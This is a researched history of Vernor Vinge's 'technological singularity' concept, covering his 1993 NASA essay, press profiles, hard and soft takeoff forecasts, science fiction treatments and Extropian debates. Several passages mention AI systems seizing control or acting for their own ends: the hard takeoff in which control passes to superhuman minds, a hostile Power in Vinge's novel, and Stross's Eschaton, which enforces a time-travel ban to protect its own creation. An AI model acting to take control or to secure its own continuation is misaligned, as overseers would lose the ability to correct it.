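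He proposed mostly practical projects. Chess tournaments could admit teams of people and computers. Decision-support software could take guidance from its users as well as give it. Office networks could make a group more effective than its members. He also considered direct links to the brain, and estimated that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who otherwise had to communicate through menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes with extreme precision. He thought the internet was advancing fastest of everything on the list, and wrote that it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". When he reread Good's 1965 essay for his 2003 notes, he found that Good had already suggested chess teams of people and machines.

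Intelligence amplification makes it hard to tell when the singularity has begun. If a person with a workstation already beats every unaided person on a test, greater-than-human intelligence exists by that standard. Vinge went further in his September 2005 talk and called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". He needed a higher threshold to keep the singularity in the future, and in 2007 he defined it as the arrival of beings who surpass humans in "every intellectual and creative dimension".

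By the end of the 1993 essay, Vinge had lost hope that amplifying human intelligence would be safe. One of his informal reviewers had objected that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge added that millions of years of deadly competition had shaped human nature, so a machine built from scratch might turn out kinder. The best case did not reassure him either, because a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble a repeating tape loop, and one that kept growing might end up with little fellow-feeling for the person it had been. He was sure only that amplification deserved consideration and might give people more options.

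### Signs that no singularity is coming

Vinge also considered what people would see if he was wrong. The philosopher John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose, who had both argued against thinking machines, might be right, or the brain might be ten billion times as powerful as the computers of 1992. In any of these cases, he wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. People would have very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". They would probably see the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

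Vinge's conclusion doesn't follow from the size of the gap alone, because at a steady rate of doubling even a ten-billionfold gap closes by the 2040s. It also requires the assumption that hardware cannot keep improving for that long without more capable machines to design it.

By 2003 he thought that he had missed the strongest objection, which concerned software. People might build hardware as powerful as a brain and still not know how to organize it. He summed this up in a half-joking law, under which the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware:

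S = c·log H.

If hardware doubles every T years, then H = H0·2^(t/T), and therefore

S = c·log H0 + (c·log 2/T)·t.

Faster computers would not set off runaway improvement if software improved by only a fixed amount in each period while hardware grew exponentially. For example, if a thousandfold gain in hardware took software from level 10 to level 20, reaching level 30 would require another thousandfold gain. Vinge advised readers to watch how large software projects fared and how well programmers applied ideas from biology.

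### What the essay added to the column

The essay repeated the column's central claims that people would soon create minds greater than their own and that the world after that would be beyond human understanding. It also kept the remark that science fiction writers had felt the effect first. The table compares the essay with the passage later writers usually quote from the column.

| Subject | Omni column, 1983 | Essay, 1993 |
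|---|---|---|
| Cause | Intelligences greater than human | The same, by four named routes |
| Date | "Soon" | Between 2005 and 2030 |
| Speed | Not stated | A runaway, perhaps "in the blink of an eye" |
| Image for the limit of foresight | The center of a black hole | "An opaque wall across the future" |
| Effect on fiction | Rules out realistic interstellar futures | Rules out even interplanetary empires |
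| What could stop it | A nuclear war, as a plot device | Hardware or theory may fall short, but bans will not work |
| Predecessors | None | Von Neumann, as Ulam reported him, and Good |
| What people can do | Not stated | Choose the starting conditions and consider amplification |

The runaway explains how minds slightly above the human level could lead to a world beyond understanding, a step missing from the 1983 passage. The essay doesn't compare the singularity to a black hole, so later accounts that trace the comparison to 1993 are wrong about Vinge's text. They may be based on a different text that appeared with it in a magazine that winter.

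### From a hotel in Ohio to the web

The invitation came from a volunteer group of scientists and engineers at NASA's Lewis Research Center, near Cleveland. Chen's *Vision 21 Symposium Announcement and Call for Papers* (1992) advertised the meeting to a Usenet group on virtual worlds on December 31. According to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the meeting was held on March 30–31 at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio. The catalog record, NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), instead lists the research center as the location. It gives the meeting's purpose as encouraging interdisciplinary thinking for the exploration and development of space over the next thousand years.

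The organizers wanted keynote speakers who had made major contributions in two fields. Vinge qualified as a mathematician and computer scientist who also wrote fiction. Moravec, whose hardware estimate Vinge had used, was also one of the four keynote speakers. NASA printed Vinge's paper first among the featured talks and later put it on its technical reports server. The agency's name may have given the essay some authority, but the meeting was held to air speculative ideas, and publishing the paper did not mean that NASA shared Vinge's forecast.

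Vinge made the essay easy to spread by including a notice at the top that let anyone copy, translate and distribute the whole text in any medium, provided they kept the notice. The 1983 Omni column had no comparable circulation.

A slightly different version appeared in the Winter 1993 issue of Whole Earth Review, a successor to Stewart Brand's Whole Earth Catalog, a guide to tools and ideas for the counterculture. Brand was guest editor. In his introduction to *Technological Singularity*, he wrote that the idea had haunted him since he read Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*. He could think of no other technical paper with so many references to science fiction. Nine of the thirty entries in Vinge's original list are works of fiction. Brand also wondered whether humanity was approaching a metaphorical "event horizon" beyond which everything becomes unrecognizable. He thus added the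 black hole comparison that Vinge had left out, in the form that best fits a limit on prediction, which may be how later writers came to associate the image with the essay.

The magazine version is shorter and lacks Good's Meta-Golden Rule, the remark about ideas spreading in eighteen months and the suggestion that the internet might reach the singularity first. Moravec's university website carried this version, *Technological Singularity*, with a narrower notice that allowed only noncommercial copying. A computer engineering website at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok hosts a copy of *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* printed from a fan's website. Its pages are dated 2554 in the Thai calendar, or 2011.

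Ray Kurzweil's website also hosts the essay, with a note that describes it as an academic paper about superhuman artificial intelligence, though the text still lists all four routes. On his own site, Vinge linked to Belorussian and Punjabi translations, saying only that he had heard of them. Their addresses belong to a web-hosting site and a discount-code site, whose owners may have published them mainly to get a link from a university, so the translations are weak evidence that the essay had readers in those languages.

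### The press profiles

*Wired* brought Vinge to a larger audience in 1995. In *Singular Visionary*, Kelly introduced the singularity as the point where a mathematical function becomes infinite and asked what it meant for culture. Vinge did not mention infinity in his answer. He called his vision "very narrow" and said that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, they will soon make, or cause to be made, smarter ones, which will end the human era. He left out networks, interfaces and biology, and he no longer gave 2030 as the limit. He now said the singularity would come within 50 years, by 2045, if his ideas were true. He added that the singularity might explain why people see no sign of alien civilizations, which may have become too strange for anyone to interact with.

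The New York Times profiled Vinge on August 2, 2001. Hafner (2001), in *A Scientist's Art*, reported that he considered the singularity probable if not inevitable, most likely between 2020 and 2040. He told her that the hard part would be making a machine equal to humans in emotion as well as intelligence, and that something much better than human would follow very quickly. Asked how quickly, he replied, "Maybe 36 hours". The profile gives no calculation for this figure, which is the most extreme version of his parenthetical claim in 1993 that superhuman machines could soon follow human-level ones. He called the subject "my usual shtick" and said that his ideas came from watching computers, not from any great research insight.

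The profile spread through the same online circles as the essay. That day, a subscriber posted the full text to the email list of the Extropians, a futurist movement, so that others would not need to register with the newspaper. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, wrote in *Venor Vinge profiled in NY Times* that Vinge had "developed and popularized" the concept. On the technology news site Slashdot, the user mindpixel recommended the article in *Vinge and the Singularity*, which drew 163 comments.

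One Slashdot reader found it funny that someone would predict the future and then rule out further predictions. A person can consistently predict an event and say that what follows is unpredictable, but the objection has more force against the parts of the essay that describe what follows. Another reader argued that the singularity had already happened with the rise of corporations, which pursue their own aims, outlive people and command more resources than any individual. Vinge could reply that corporations are not more intelligent than people, but that reply is harder to make given his own interest in networks and teams as superhuman entities.

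The New York Times published another profile of Vinge in August 2008. Orzel (2008), in *singularity and its discontent*, liked the profile, though he was no great fan of the singularity and observed that any article on Vinge will necessarily dwell on it.

### Soft and hard takeoff

The 1993 essay described a single, very fast transition, but in his 2003 notes Vinge distinguished two kinds. In a hard takeoff, control passes to superhuman minds within a few hundred hours. In a soft takeoff, the transition lasts decades, perhaps more than a century, and leaves time for planning and experiment.

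He shortened both in 2005. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, told an audience of computer professionals that a hard takeoff would take a few days or even hours and a soft one years. That September, at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge put the hard takeoff at perhaps under 100 hours, without obvious warning signs. His forecasts had by then varied considerably:

| Year | Occasion | Arrival | Length of the transition |
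|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Essay | 2005–2030 | Perhaps "the blink of an eye" |
| 1995 | Interview with Kelly | By 2045 | Not stated |
| 2001 | Profile by Hafner | 2020–2040 | Maybe 36 hours from human-level to far better |
| 2003 | Notes to the essay | 2005–2030 "still reasonable" | Hard: a few hundred hours. Soft: decades or longer |
| April 2005 | USENIX talk | Not stated | Hard: days or hours. Soft: years |
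| September 2005 | Accelerating Change talk | Not stated | Hard: perhaps under 100 hours. Soft: years |

Vinge saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff, but he dreaded a hard one, which would resemble an earthquake more than a social change and might be impossible to plan for. It could begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing success or at the climax of an arms race. In 2003 he had called a race between two states the most nightmarish version, since the rivals might give up all human judgment in its last few hours.

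In September 2005, Vinge also gave intelligence amplification a clearer purpose. He said it might not slow the transition, but it could help researchers keep up with events and bring many thoughtful people into the decisions. His friend Mike Gannis objected that humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage", which machines might lack. Vinge accepted the danger and proposed to reduce it by encouraging public research and spreading the benefits widely. He thought secret military work could not be stopped in any case.

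A soft takeoff also made the term less precise. Vinge allowed that people might dispute when such a transition began and ended, which fits poorly with a "point" where old models fail. In 1995 he had called what comes after the singularity completely unknowable, but now he called it "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before.

### If the singularity does not happen

At USENIX Vinge had warned his audience not to trust any trend extrapolation, however sophisticated. In 1993, by contrast, he had based his date for the singularity largely on one. He recommended working out several credible scenarios and watching for their symptoms. He offered four, including the singularity and an electronic catastrophe that left the world without working computers.

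In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) spent most of a lecture on alternatives to the singularity. He spoke on February 15 in a series on long-term thinking run by the Long Now Foundation, which Brand had helped to found. To address the series' subject, he had to consider alternatives, because he held that a singularity makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. He said that life after it is as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm.

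Vinge called the early years of a world without a singularity the "Age of Failed Dreams". In this scenario, programmers never learn to exploit powerful hardware, and their largest projects collapse. Customers then stop paying for faster chips, so manufacturers slow down even though they have reached no physical limit. Research that depends on better computers also stagnates. In 2040, aging enthusiasts wander their retirement homes asking where the singularity is. The 1993 essay had predicted a similar leveling off, but attributed it to a shortage of computing power or engineers' failure to automate design, rather than to software failures that reduced demand for hardware.

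Vinge sketched three longer futures from there. In one, nations under environmental stress return to nuclear confrontation and destroy civilization. In another, population declines peacefully and a long golden age follows. In the third, which he named "The Wheel of Time", disasters and recoveries alternate for thousands of years. His main remedy for all of them was self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth. These would require the cost of reaching orbit, then $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram, to fall at least tenfold.

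Vinge had not given up his forecast. In his notes, he called the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" of the near future. This could be true even if the singularity were improbable, for example if catastrophe had a 60 percent chance, the singularity 25 percent and everything else 15 percent.

The host's summary, Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), drops the qualification and calls the singularity "the most likely outcome". It defines the singularity as a transformation through self-accelerating technologies, with AI as the driving force, whereas Vinge's notes define it by the creation of superior beings and allow that people might become those beings themselves. During questions, Brand asked how long AI systems would be clever enough to exterminate humanity but not yet wise enough to keep it as a backup, and Vinge answered "About four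 hours".

### The obituaries of 2024

Vinge died on March 20, 2024, at 79. Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024) gave the cause as Parkinson's disease and credited him with "introducing the technological singularity concept". This is fair if the concept is his linking of the word to greater-than-human intelligence, though Vinge himself had attributed the idea of a runaway to Good and the word to von Neumann.

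Sandomir (2024) wrote in the New York Times obituary, *Vernor Vinge, innovative science fiction novelist, dies at 79*, that Vinge had "hypothesized that artificial intelligence would outstrip human intelligence" soon after his novella of the 1980s. That describes Good's 1965 hypothesis better than Vinge's contribution, and it omits the limit of foresight that had led Vinge to choose the word "singularity". Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died* more cautiously called him one of the first prominent thinkers to conceptualize a technological singularity. The SF Encyclopedia's entry on Vinge credits the 1993 paper with putting forward the influential concept and adds that later science fiction often addressed it.

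## How science fiction writers used the idea

Many readers first encountered the singularity in novels and stories, whose writers had a practical reason to care about it. If superhuman minds soon create a world that people cannot understand, stories set in that world will be hard to write. Writers cannot invent a superhuman character's thoughts if they are unable to think them themselves. Writers of hard science fiction also base their settings on known science, which would be a poor guide to a world that such minds had remade.

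Writers had long made characters seem brilliant by spending a month on a reply that the character gives in a second, or by planting the clues that a detective later notices. These methods work for a mind that is merely fast, which Vinge called weak superhumanity, but not for the strong kind. Vinge recalled that when he proposed a story in the 1960s about the first person with amplified intelligence, *Analog* editor John W. Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

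Science fiction writers also had a newer problem with settings. Vinge recalled in *Technological Singularity* that they could once place superhuman minds millions of years in the future, but no longer. He expected other arts to have the same difficulty, and he had heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects when ordinary technology could produce anything visible.

### Skipping over the event

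In *Marooned in Realtime*, which Analog serialized in 1986, Vinge's characters miss the singularity because they are inside "bobbles", spherical fields in which time stops. A person in a bobble notices nothing while years or ages pass outside. In the 23rd century nearly everyone on Earth disappears. A few hundred people in bobbles escape whatever happened and come out to an empty planet. The main action takes place about 50 million years from now.

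Nobody in the book saw the event, so Vinge never has to show it. The survivors argue over whether aliens attacked or humanity turned itself into something greater. Those who entered their bobbles last have the most advanced equipment and remember a world the others find hard to understand, but even they don't know what happened. The plot follows a detective solving an ordinary human crime, the murder of Marta Korolev, one of the group's leaders. Someone strands her outside while the others jump ahead in time, and she lives out her life alone, leaving a journal that the detective reads.

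The novel uses geology and biology to convey the size of the change. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (Ramshackle Vampire, 2012) says Vinge was probably the first science fiction author to make geological time vivid on a human scale, through new species, reshaped continents and a slower rotation of the Earth. These changes follow from known science, but the novel does not describe the few decades in which humanity vanished.

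Some readers took the idea for pure invention. The novelist Jo Walton, who read Vinge's novel in 1987, recalls in Reactor's *The Singularity Problem and Non-Problem* (2008) that she was astonished to find an afterword in which he claimed to believe in the singularity. She also writes that he came up with the idea in this novel, but his Omni column appeared three years earlier. Max More, who helped to found the Extropian movement, recalls in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* that he read the novel in May 1989.

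### Limiting intelligence by region

Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* points out that Vinge solved the problem by dividing the world in time in his bobble novels and in space in other work. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of nature vary with distance from the center of the galaxy. Even human-level intelligence is impossible in the Unthinking Depths at the core. Earth lies farther out, in the Slow Zone, where human minds can function but superhuman intelligence and faster-than-light travel are impossible. Ships can travel faster than light in the next region, the Beyond, where many species trade and quarrel. Superhuman minds, called Powers, can exist only in the outermost region, the Transcend.

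Vinge called the zones a "magical assumption" in his interview with Lightspeed. They let him combine three or four kinds of hard science fiction in one universe. Without them, he would have had to move forward in time as technology improved to include each kind. He described the zones to Blaschke as "a very tunable restriction on progress".

The plot depends on the zones as well. Human researchers at the edge of the Transcend wake an ancient, hostile Power. One ship escapes with a possible countermeasure and lands near the bottom of the Beyond, on a planet whose doglike natives are intelligent only in small packs. The Power cannot function fully there and has to pursue the ship through lesser agents, so humans and packs can affect the outcome. Readers learn about the Powers mainly through their messages, their effects and the people they use. At the end, the countermeasure extends the Slow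 Zone across part of the galaxy, which destroys the Power and strands many civilizations.

In the novel, whether superhuman minds can appear depends on the zone rather than the date, and Earth could never produce one. Vinge published it a year before he told the NASA symposium that such minds would probably arrive within thirty years. The novel's physics, which he did not mean as a forecast, allowed him to write about starships without giving up his view of the real future.

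### A human witness

Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction" (1989) follows an ordinary woman through the singularity, an idea one character credits to "Vernor and Vinge". At first she wants none of the new technology. Then a pill repairs her back, and later technologies give her renewed youth, a link between her brain and computers, and eventually a mind far beyond the human range. In *The Gentle Seduction*, Leveau-Vallier (2016) explains that each breakthrough worries her until she tries it, and then "it just didn't seem to matter". According to WordDisk's *Marc Stiegler*, many other people lack the mental strength to survive the change, while her firm sense of who she is helps humanity through its first meeting with an alien mind.

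Stiegler thus turned the argument of Vinge's roboticist friend into a plot in which the heroine can still understand the world because her own intelligence rises with it. Since the reader's intelligence does not rise, Stiegler can report that the heroine understands the new world but cannot show what she understands. Because her intelligence rises in small steps, it is easier to believe that she remains the same person than to imagine what she has become.

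Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of one family as a singularity gradually unfolds. Manfred Macx, an inventor who gives his ideas away, relies so heavily on the software in his glasses that he is confused and helpless when a thief takes them. His daughter Amber travels to another star as an uploaded mind, a copy of a person running on a computer. Meanwhile, machines take the planets apart to build a Matrioshka brain, a set of nested computing shells around the Sun. Its inhabitants trade under rules that no unaltered human can follow, and they gradually push the family out of the inner solar system.

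The novel stays readable because people still recognize the family's troubles with money, marriage and children. The SF Encyclopedia observes that the characters watch the remaking of the solar system from outside and keep their essential humanity despite uploading and reincarnation. Vinge told Lightspeed that the book was probably the "most courageous walkthrough" of the singularity in fiction, but added that Stross had stopped claiming realism for the part set in the 2070s.

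Stross also has his characters argue about what the word means, a quarrel that a novelist could expect readers to enjoy by 2005. One character dates the singularity to 1969, when computers exchanged the first messages on the network that became the internet, because nobody before then could have predicted the world that followed. Another calls the idea religious junk.

Other stories have witnesses who do not take part in the change. In Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, a 1983 story that he expanded into a novel in 1985, intelligent cells transform most of North America while a few people who are immune watch. Ken Liu's "Staying Behind", excerpted on the University of Oxford's podcast *Narrative Futures* (2020), opens with the line, "After the singularity, most people chose to die." The narrator means that they uploaded their minds, which those who stay behind consider death. The uploaded see those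 who stay as people who failed to reach a life raft. Liu doesn't have to describe life inside the machines because the narrator has never been there.

### Placing the event in the past

Stross had already tried another approach in *Singularity Sky* (2003). Long before the story begins, a superhuman AI called the Eschaton emerged from Earth's computer networks, moved most of the human population to distant planets and left a warning against time travel. It has hardly explained itself since. It enforces the ban because changing the past might prevent its own creation, a motive readers can follow without understanding its mind.

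The ban also drives the plot. The New Republic, a backward empire that restricts technology, sends a war fleet through time to reach one of its colonies before an enemy does. The enemy is the Festival, a fleet of uploaded minds and machines that has dropped telephones from the sky and offers the colonists anything they want in return for entertaining information. The colonists ask for machines that can make almost anything, and their society falls apart within weeks.

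The novel therefore contains two upheavals. The Eschaton fits Vinge's definition, but the colony's collapse does not, because a sudden flood of technology from outside overwhelms the colonists. A review in Strange Horizons opens by defining the singularity as the point at which people's understanding of future technology and society breaks down, and adds that the word can also refer to the rate of technological change. Both of these broader meanings fit the colony about as well as they fit the Eschaton.

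### A singularity that never came

*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), Vinge's prequel to *A Fire Upon the Deep*, takes place thousands of years from now among people who are still recognizably human. They have slower-than-light starships, long lives and powerful computers, but no superhuman minds. In his *Talk for USENIX'05*, Vinge listed the novel under a scenario in which progress in hardware and software has leveled off and programming becomes "a choice between software archeology and re-inventing the wheel". Pham Nuwen, one of the main characters, can find forgotten functions in programs that people have been adding to for thousands of years.

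Because the singularity failed and there is no AI in the book, its villains, a slaveholding society called the Emergents, use human minds for work that a reader might have expected thinking machines to do. They use an engineered infection to fix a person's whole attention on one specialty, then wire these people into their systems to translate, plan and keep watch.

Readers of the earlier novel know that the characters live in the Slow Zone, where superhuman intelligence is impossible, but the characters do not know about the zones. They think the ancient hopes for AI failed, as such hopes might in a real future where software proved too hard. Vinge told Lightspeed that his 2007 lecture on a future without a singularity was plainly the background to this novel. The novel came out eight years before the lecture, so he had worked out much of the case against his own forecast in fiction first.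 In his notes for the lecture, Vinge wrote that a good science fiction writer should always consider alternative outcomes.

### From Vinge's name to a common word

Dated quotations in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction show how the term became familiar within the genre. In Stiegler's 1989 story, a character still had to define it and name its supposed inventors. Stiegler also wrote "Hypermedia and the Singularity" that year, and both pieces are in his collection *The Gentle Seduction* (Stiegler 1990).

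Five years later, at least some science fiction readers no longer needed the word explained. In the spring 1994 issue of Science Fiction Eye, a fan-run magazine of criticism, an anonymous writer joked about an "illness" whose sufferers talk excitedly about the singularity. They see no point in working in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics, which bores them, or genetic engineering, which they consider obsolete. The writer does not mention Vinge or explain the term, and begins by assuming that everyone has seen the effects. The joke mocks people who act as if the singularity had already made present-day technology irrelevant, so the word had acquired recognizable enthusiasts.

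In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Stone Canal* (1996), the word appears in a political speech. The speaker wants to control or contain any AI that can improve itself, and promises that "the day will come when we control the Singularity", as people learned to control fire. The speaker uses the word in a sense close to Vinge's, but rejects Vinge's claim that nobody could control the Singularity.

These few examples, which volunteers found for a dictionary, are not enough to establish how common the word was, but they show that a writer could use it without a definition by 1994. General readers still needed one in 1997, when Damien Broderick's nonfiction book *The Spike* introduced it as "a technological singularity, as it's been termed".

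### "The Rapture for nerds"

The best-known joke about the singularity comes from MacLeod's next novel, *The Cassini Division* (1998), in which a character calls it "the Rapture for nerds". Some Protestants believe that in the Rapture, Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven before the world's final troubles. The joke compares this belief with the hope of leaving the body behind by uploading the mind.

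*The Cassini Division* is a sequel to *The Stone Canal*. Publishers Weekly describes its setting as a 24th-century solar system still recovering from a disastrous clash with former humans who uploaded themselves, settled on Jupiter, and are now godlike and possibly insane. The heroine, Ellen May Ngwethu, belongs to the military force that guards humanity against them. Glenn (2020), in *Diamond Age 75 (53)*, notes that the force plans to strike first, although it cannot understand its enemy's goals.

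In the novel the joke comes from, the singularity has already happened, and its products live on Jupiter. The character who makes the joke is mocking people who longed for the singularity, and she has a side in the conflict. Later writers who use the phrase to dismiss the singularity as a fantasy give it a meaning that the plot contradicts.

People soon used the phrase "the Rapture for nerds" apart from the story. Shalizi's review of the novel, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, puts it in parentheses after "the Singularity" as though it were a synonym. Cory Doctorow and Stross changed one word of it for the title of their comic novel *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012), which they also released free online. When they discussed the book on The WELL in *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), a reader who had seen the phrase somewhere wondered whether it came from one of Stross's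 novels. Another participant traced it to MacLeod.

The same year, James Patrick Kelly and John Kessel edited *Digital Rapture: The Singularity Anthology*, which combines fiction with nonfiction and includes Vinge's 1993 essay. The singularity had begun as a warning to science fiction writers and was now the theme of an anthology. The title refers to the joke comparing the singularity to the Christian Rapture.

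### Writers who rejected the premise

The novelist Geoff Ryman and his students at the Clarion West writing workshop issued the Mundane Manifesto in 2004. According to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Geoff Ryman*, its rules included no interstellar travel, no aliens and no alternative universes. Like Vinge, the Mundanes thought realistic writers should give up galactic empires, but their reason was that interstellar travel is improbable. Ryman said in Locus' *Geoff Ryman* (2011) that Mundane fiction was about "total social change", which stories of effortless interstellar travel tended to leave out.

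The manifesto left more room for the singularity than for starships. It expressly welcomed robotics, virtual realities, enhanced genomes and nanotechnology, which could lead to greater-than-human intelligence in several of the ways Vinge had described. The novelist S. Andrew Swann thought the manifesto's limits could be a worthwhile exercise, but said he would use them to write "a complete gonzo post-singularity story".

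Other replies concerned the rules themselves. Alfar (2004), in *telling people what to write*, granted that a narrow focus sometimes produces great work but warned that writers who did nothing else might not develop. Wrong Questions' *It's Almost Obligatory* (2005) listed recent novels that already met most of the requirements, including Ryman's *Air*, which suggests that the genre already supplied what the movement was demanding. Rucker (2007), in *On Mundane SF*, imagined a student who wanted to write like Jane Austen but had settled for science fiction because it was easier to publish. Futurismic's *Geoff Ryman on Mundane SF* was sympathetic but judged that the Mundanes had angered many more people than they had inspired. Ryman later called the manifesto "jokey".

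Walton attacked the singularity directly in 2008, for nearly the opposite reason. She wanted more stories with aliens and spaceships, and she blamed the singularity for making authors afraid to write them. She quoted Stross, who had called it "the turd in the punchbowl" of writing about the future. She wrote in Reactor that authors now felt they had to either portray people who are by definition beyond comprehension or explain why no singularity had occurred.

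Walton's argument against the forecast was that technologies improve quickly and then level off. Someone in 1950 who extrapolated from the recent growth in travel speeds would have expected faster-than-light ships by 1983, yet jets in 2008 were hardly faster than those of 1950. This is a fair warning about trends, but her other example, that computers were only incrementally better than in 1987, was a bad one because typical machines had become more than a thousand times faster. Her complaint about fiction does not depend on the forecast, since novelists can ignore the singularity just as they can use faster-than-light travel without believing in it.

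Bruce Sterling, a leading cyberpunk novelist, thought the idea gave writers too much freedom. In a 2004 talk quoted by ArtLung, he said that it was a great place for a science fiction novel but otherwise made very little sense. An author can explain any oddity by saying that a singularity passed through and left pieces of itself behind, "bending the plot any way I want", like the gods at Troy. Vinge had feared that incomprehensible minds would make stories impossible. Sterling objected that they let a writer make anything happen, which removes the discipline that hard science fiction is supposed to have. His criticism applies to the Festival in *Singularity Sky*, which can grant almost any wish. It applies less to the zones, because Vinge fixed in advance what could happen in each.

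### New versions in 2025 and 2026

Some recent fiction again follows a witness to the singularity. Richard Ngo, who had worked at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, names Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction" as an inspiration for *The Gentle Romance*, a story published in January 2025. It begins closer to the present than Stiegler's story, with a lonely programmer reluctantly turning on the AI assistant in his glasses. He later uses a model of his own reasoning, a brain scanner and an implant, and then he and his wife leave their bodies and merge into one mind.

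Ngo marks the merger by changing the pronoun from "he" to "ze". The new being has children who grow up entirely in virtual worlds and soon spend most of their time in places too alien for their parent to follow. Like Stiegler, Ngo does not depict the strangest minds directly, but he makes them the children of the character who witnesses the change. At the end, the merged mind temporarily separates, and "he" looks back on his younger self with love, as his assistant had predicted near the beginning.

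The story gave its title to a collection of 22 stories that Ngo published in December 2025. In *Book Announcement*, Ngo says the stories all involve a struggle to hold on to identity during radical technological change. One of the new stories, "Lentando", is set in a future inspired by *Accelerando* and follows a consultant whose copies face deletion. In an endorsement on Allstora's *Gentle Romance* page, the novelist Hannu Rajaniemi says experience with real AI systems has made countless older AI plots obsolete. Although the endorsement is meant to sell the book, the opening of the title story supports his point, since the hero's first assistant already resembles products that readers use.

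Stiegler's original 1989 story also found new readers, some of whom treated it as a forecast to check or a policy to argue about. A Hacker News discussion around the start of 2026, which frontpage reproduces, drew more than a hundred comments. One reader recalled the story's line that the singularity would take at least a hundred years, and thought it was now less than 20 years away. Another called the story a "vision for the future", and a third called it "technology propaganda" because the heroine's doubts always give way.

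## Online futurists and the split into several meanings

The Extropians, a futurist movement of the late 1980s and 1990s, hoped to live through the singularity. Their email list hosted some of the early debate about it, and by 1998 subscribers were using the word for several claims that could be true or false independently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young subscriber who wanted to build a thinking machine, then began promoting the singularity as a goal. In 2000 he helped found an institute that had "Singularity" in its name until 2013.

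### The Extropians' version

Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine Extropy in 1988. According to *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, many readers already agreed with its ideas but had no name for them. Extropians wanted to overcome human limits, including death, and they supported projects that most people found strange, such as cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. The Observer (1995) described their T-shirts, handshake and greeting, "Upward and Outward!" Some members took new names as a step toward remaking themselves. More had been Max O'Connor, and another member called himself Mark Plus.

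They coined other words just as freely. More (2001) posted an update of an Extropian lexicon he had first compiled almost ten years earlier. It defines the singularity as a point or short period when "our self-guided evolutionary development accelerates enormously", so that nobody can reliably conceive of what comes after it. The entry lists nanotechnology, neuroscience, AI and perhaps uploading as the driving forces. It credits Vinge but gives the year as 1986, when *Marooned in Realtime* appeared, instead of 1983, the year of his Omni column.

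This definition keeps Vinge's limit on foresight but drops the cause he gave for it, the creation of a greater intelligence. In the lexicon, people direct their own evolution, and AI is one of several tools they use. Extropians who planned to become posthuman could therefore think of the singularity as something they would bring about themselves.

Other definitions were in use. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, kept a website of links and commentary called the Transhuman Page. Its page *The Singularity* says there is "no clear definition", but that people usually mean a time when change is too fast for anyone today to imagine. It adds that the Extropians' FAQ used the word for the time when technology develops fastest. That definition implies that progress slows afterward, which Vinge's runaway does not require.

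In *Re: Black Goo* (1997), the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to defining the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, a definition that another subscriber, Dan Clemmensen, attributed to Vinge. Bostrom replied that such a singularity depends on the observer, because it would not occur for someone who found a way to predict something meaningful about the future of intelligence, even if progress accelerated immensely. He suggested calling the limit on prediction "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the burst of progress. He also worried that people were using the limit as an excuse to stop thinking, and noted that Eric Drexler had warned against this at Extro3, an Extropian conference.

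Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991. It originally meant anyone who advocated the idea that technology would cause a singularity in human history, whether or not they acted on it. For years few people used the word. Max More had still not added it to his lexicon in 2001, though he called the omission obvious.

### *The Spike*

The Australian novelist and critic Damien Broderick introduced general readers to the subject in *The Spike* (1997). He chose the title because a graph of technological progress over time seemed to him to rise like a spike. The following year he wrote that some scientists expected the singularity around 2050, or as early as 2020. He described Vinge's idea as "just a barrier to confident anticipation of future technologies".

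Broderick admitted that the forecast resembled religious prophecies of the end of the world, and he regretted that its timing fell so near the millennium. He still thought people should discuss it publicly, because if they dismissed it as too frightening or too silly, they would lose their chance to influence what happened.

Broderick called the curve exponential, but an exponential curve has no spike at any particular date. Suppose computing power doubles every two years. On a graph that ends in 2050, the curve looks flat until about 2040, when it stands at 3 percent of its final height. Extending the graph to 2100 moves the apparent start of the steep part to about 2090. Broderick's idea also needs a measure of the fastest change that people can foresee or keep up with.

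### The discussion of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the singularity strayed too widely to test any one claim. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that he invited 34 people, counting himself, to write about Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. From September 6 to 20, 1998, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians' list.

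Hanson had invited I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, but none of them sent a comment. The discussion therefore included the views of economists, physicists, novelists and committed futurists, but not those of the best-known AI researchers he had invited. *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) reprinted eight of the thirteen comments.

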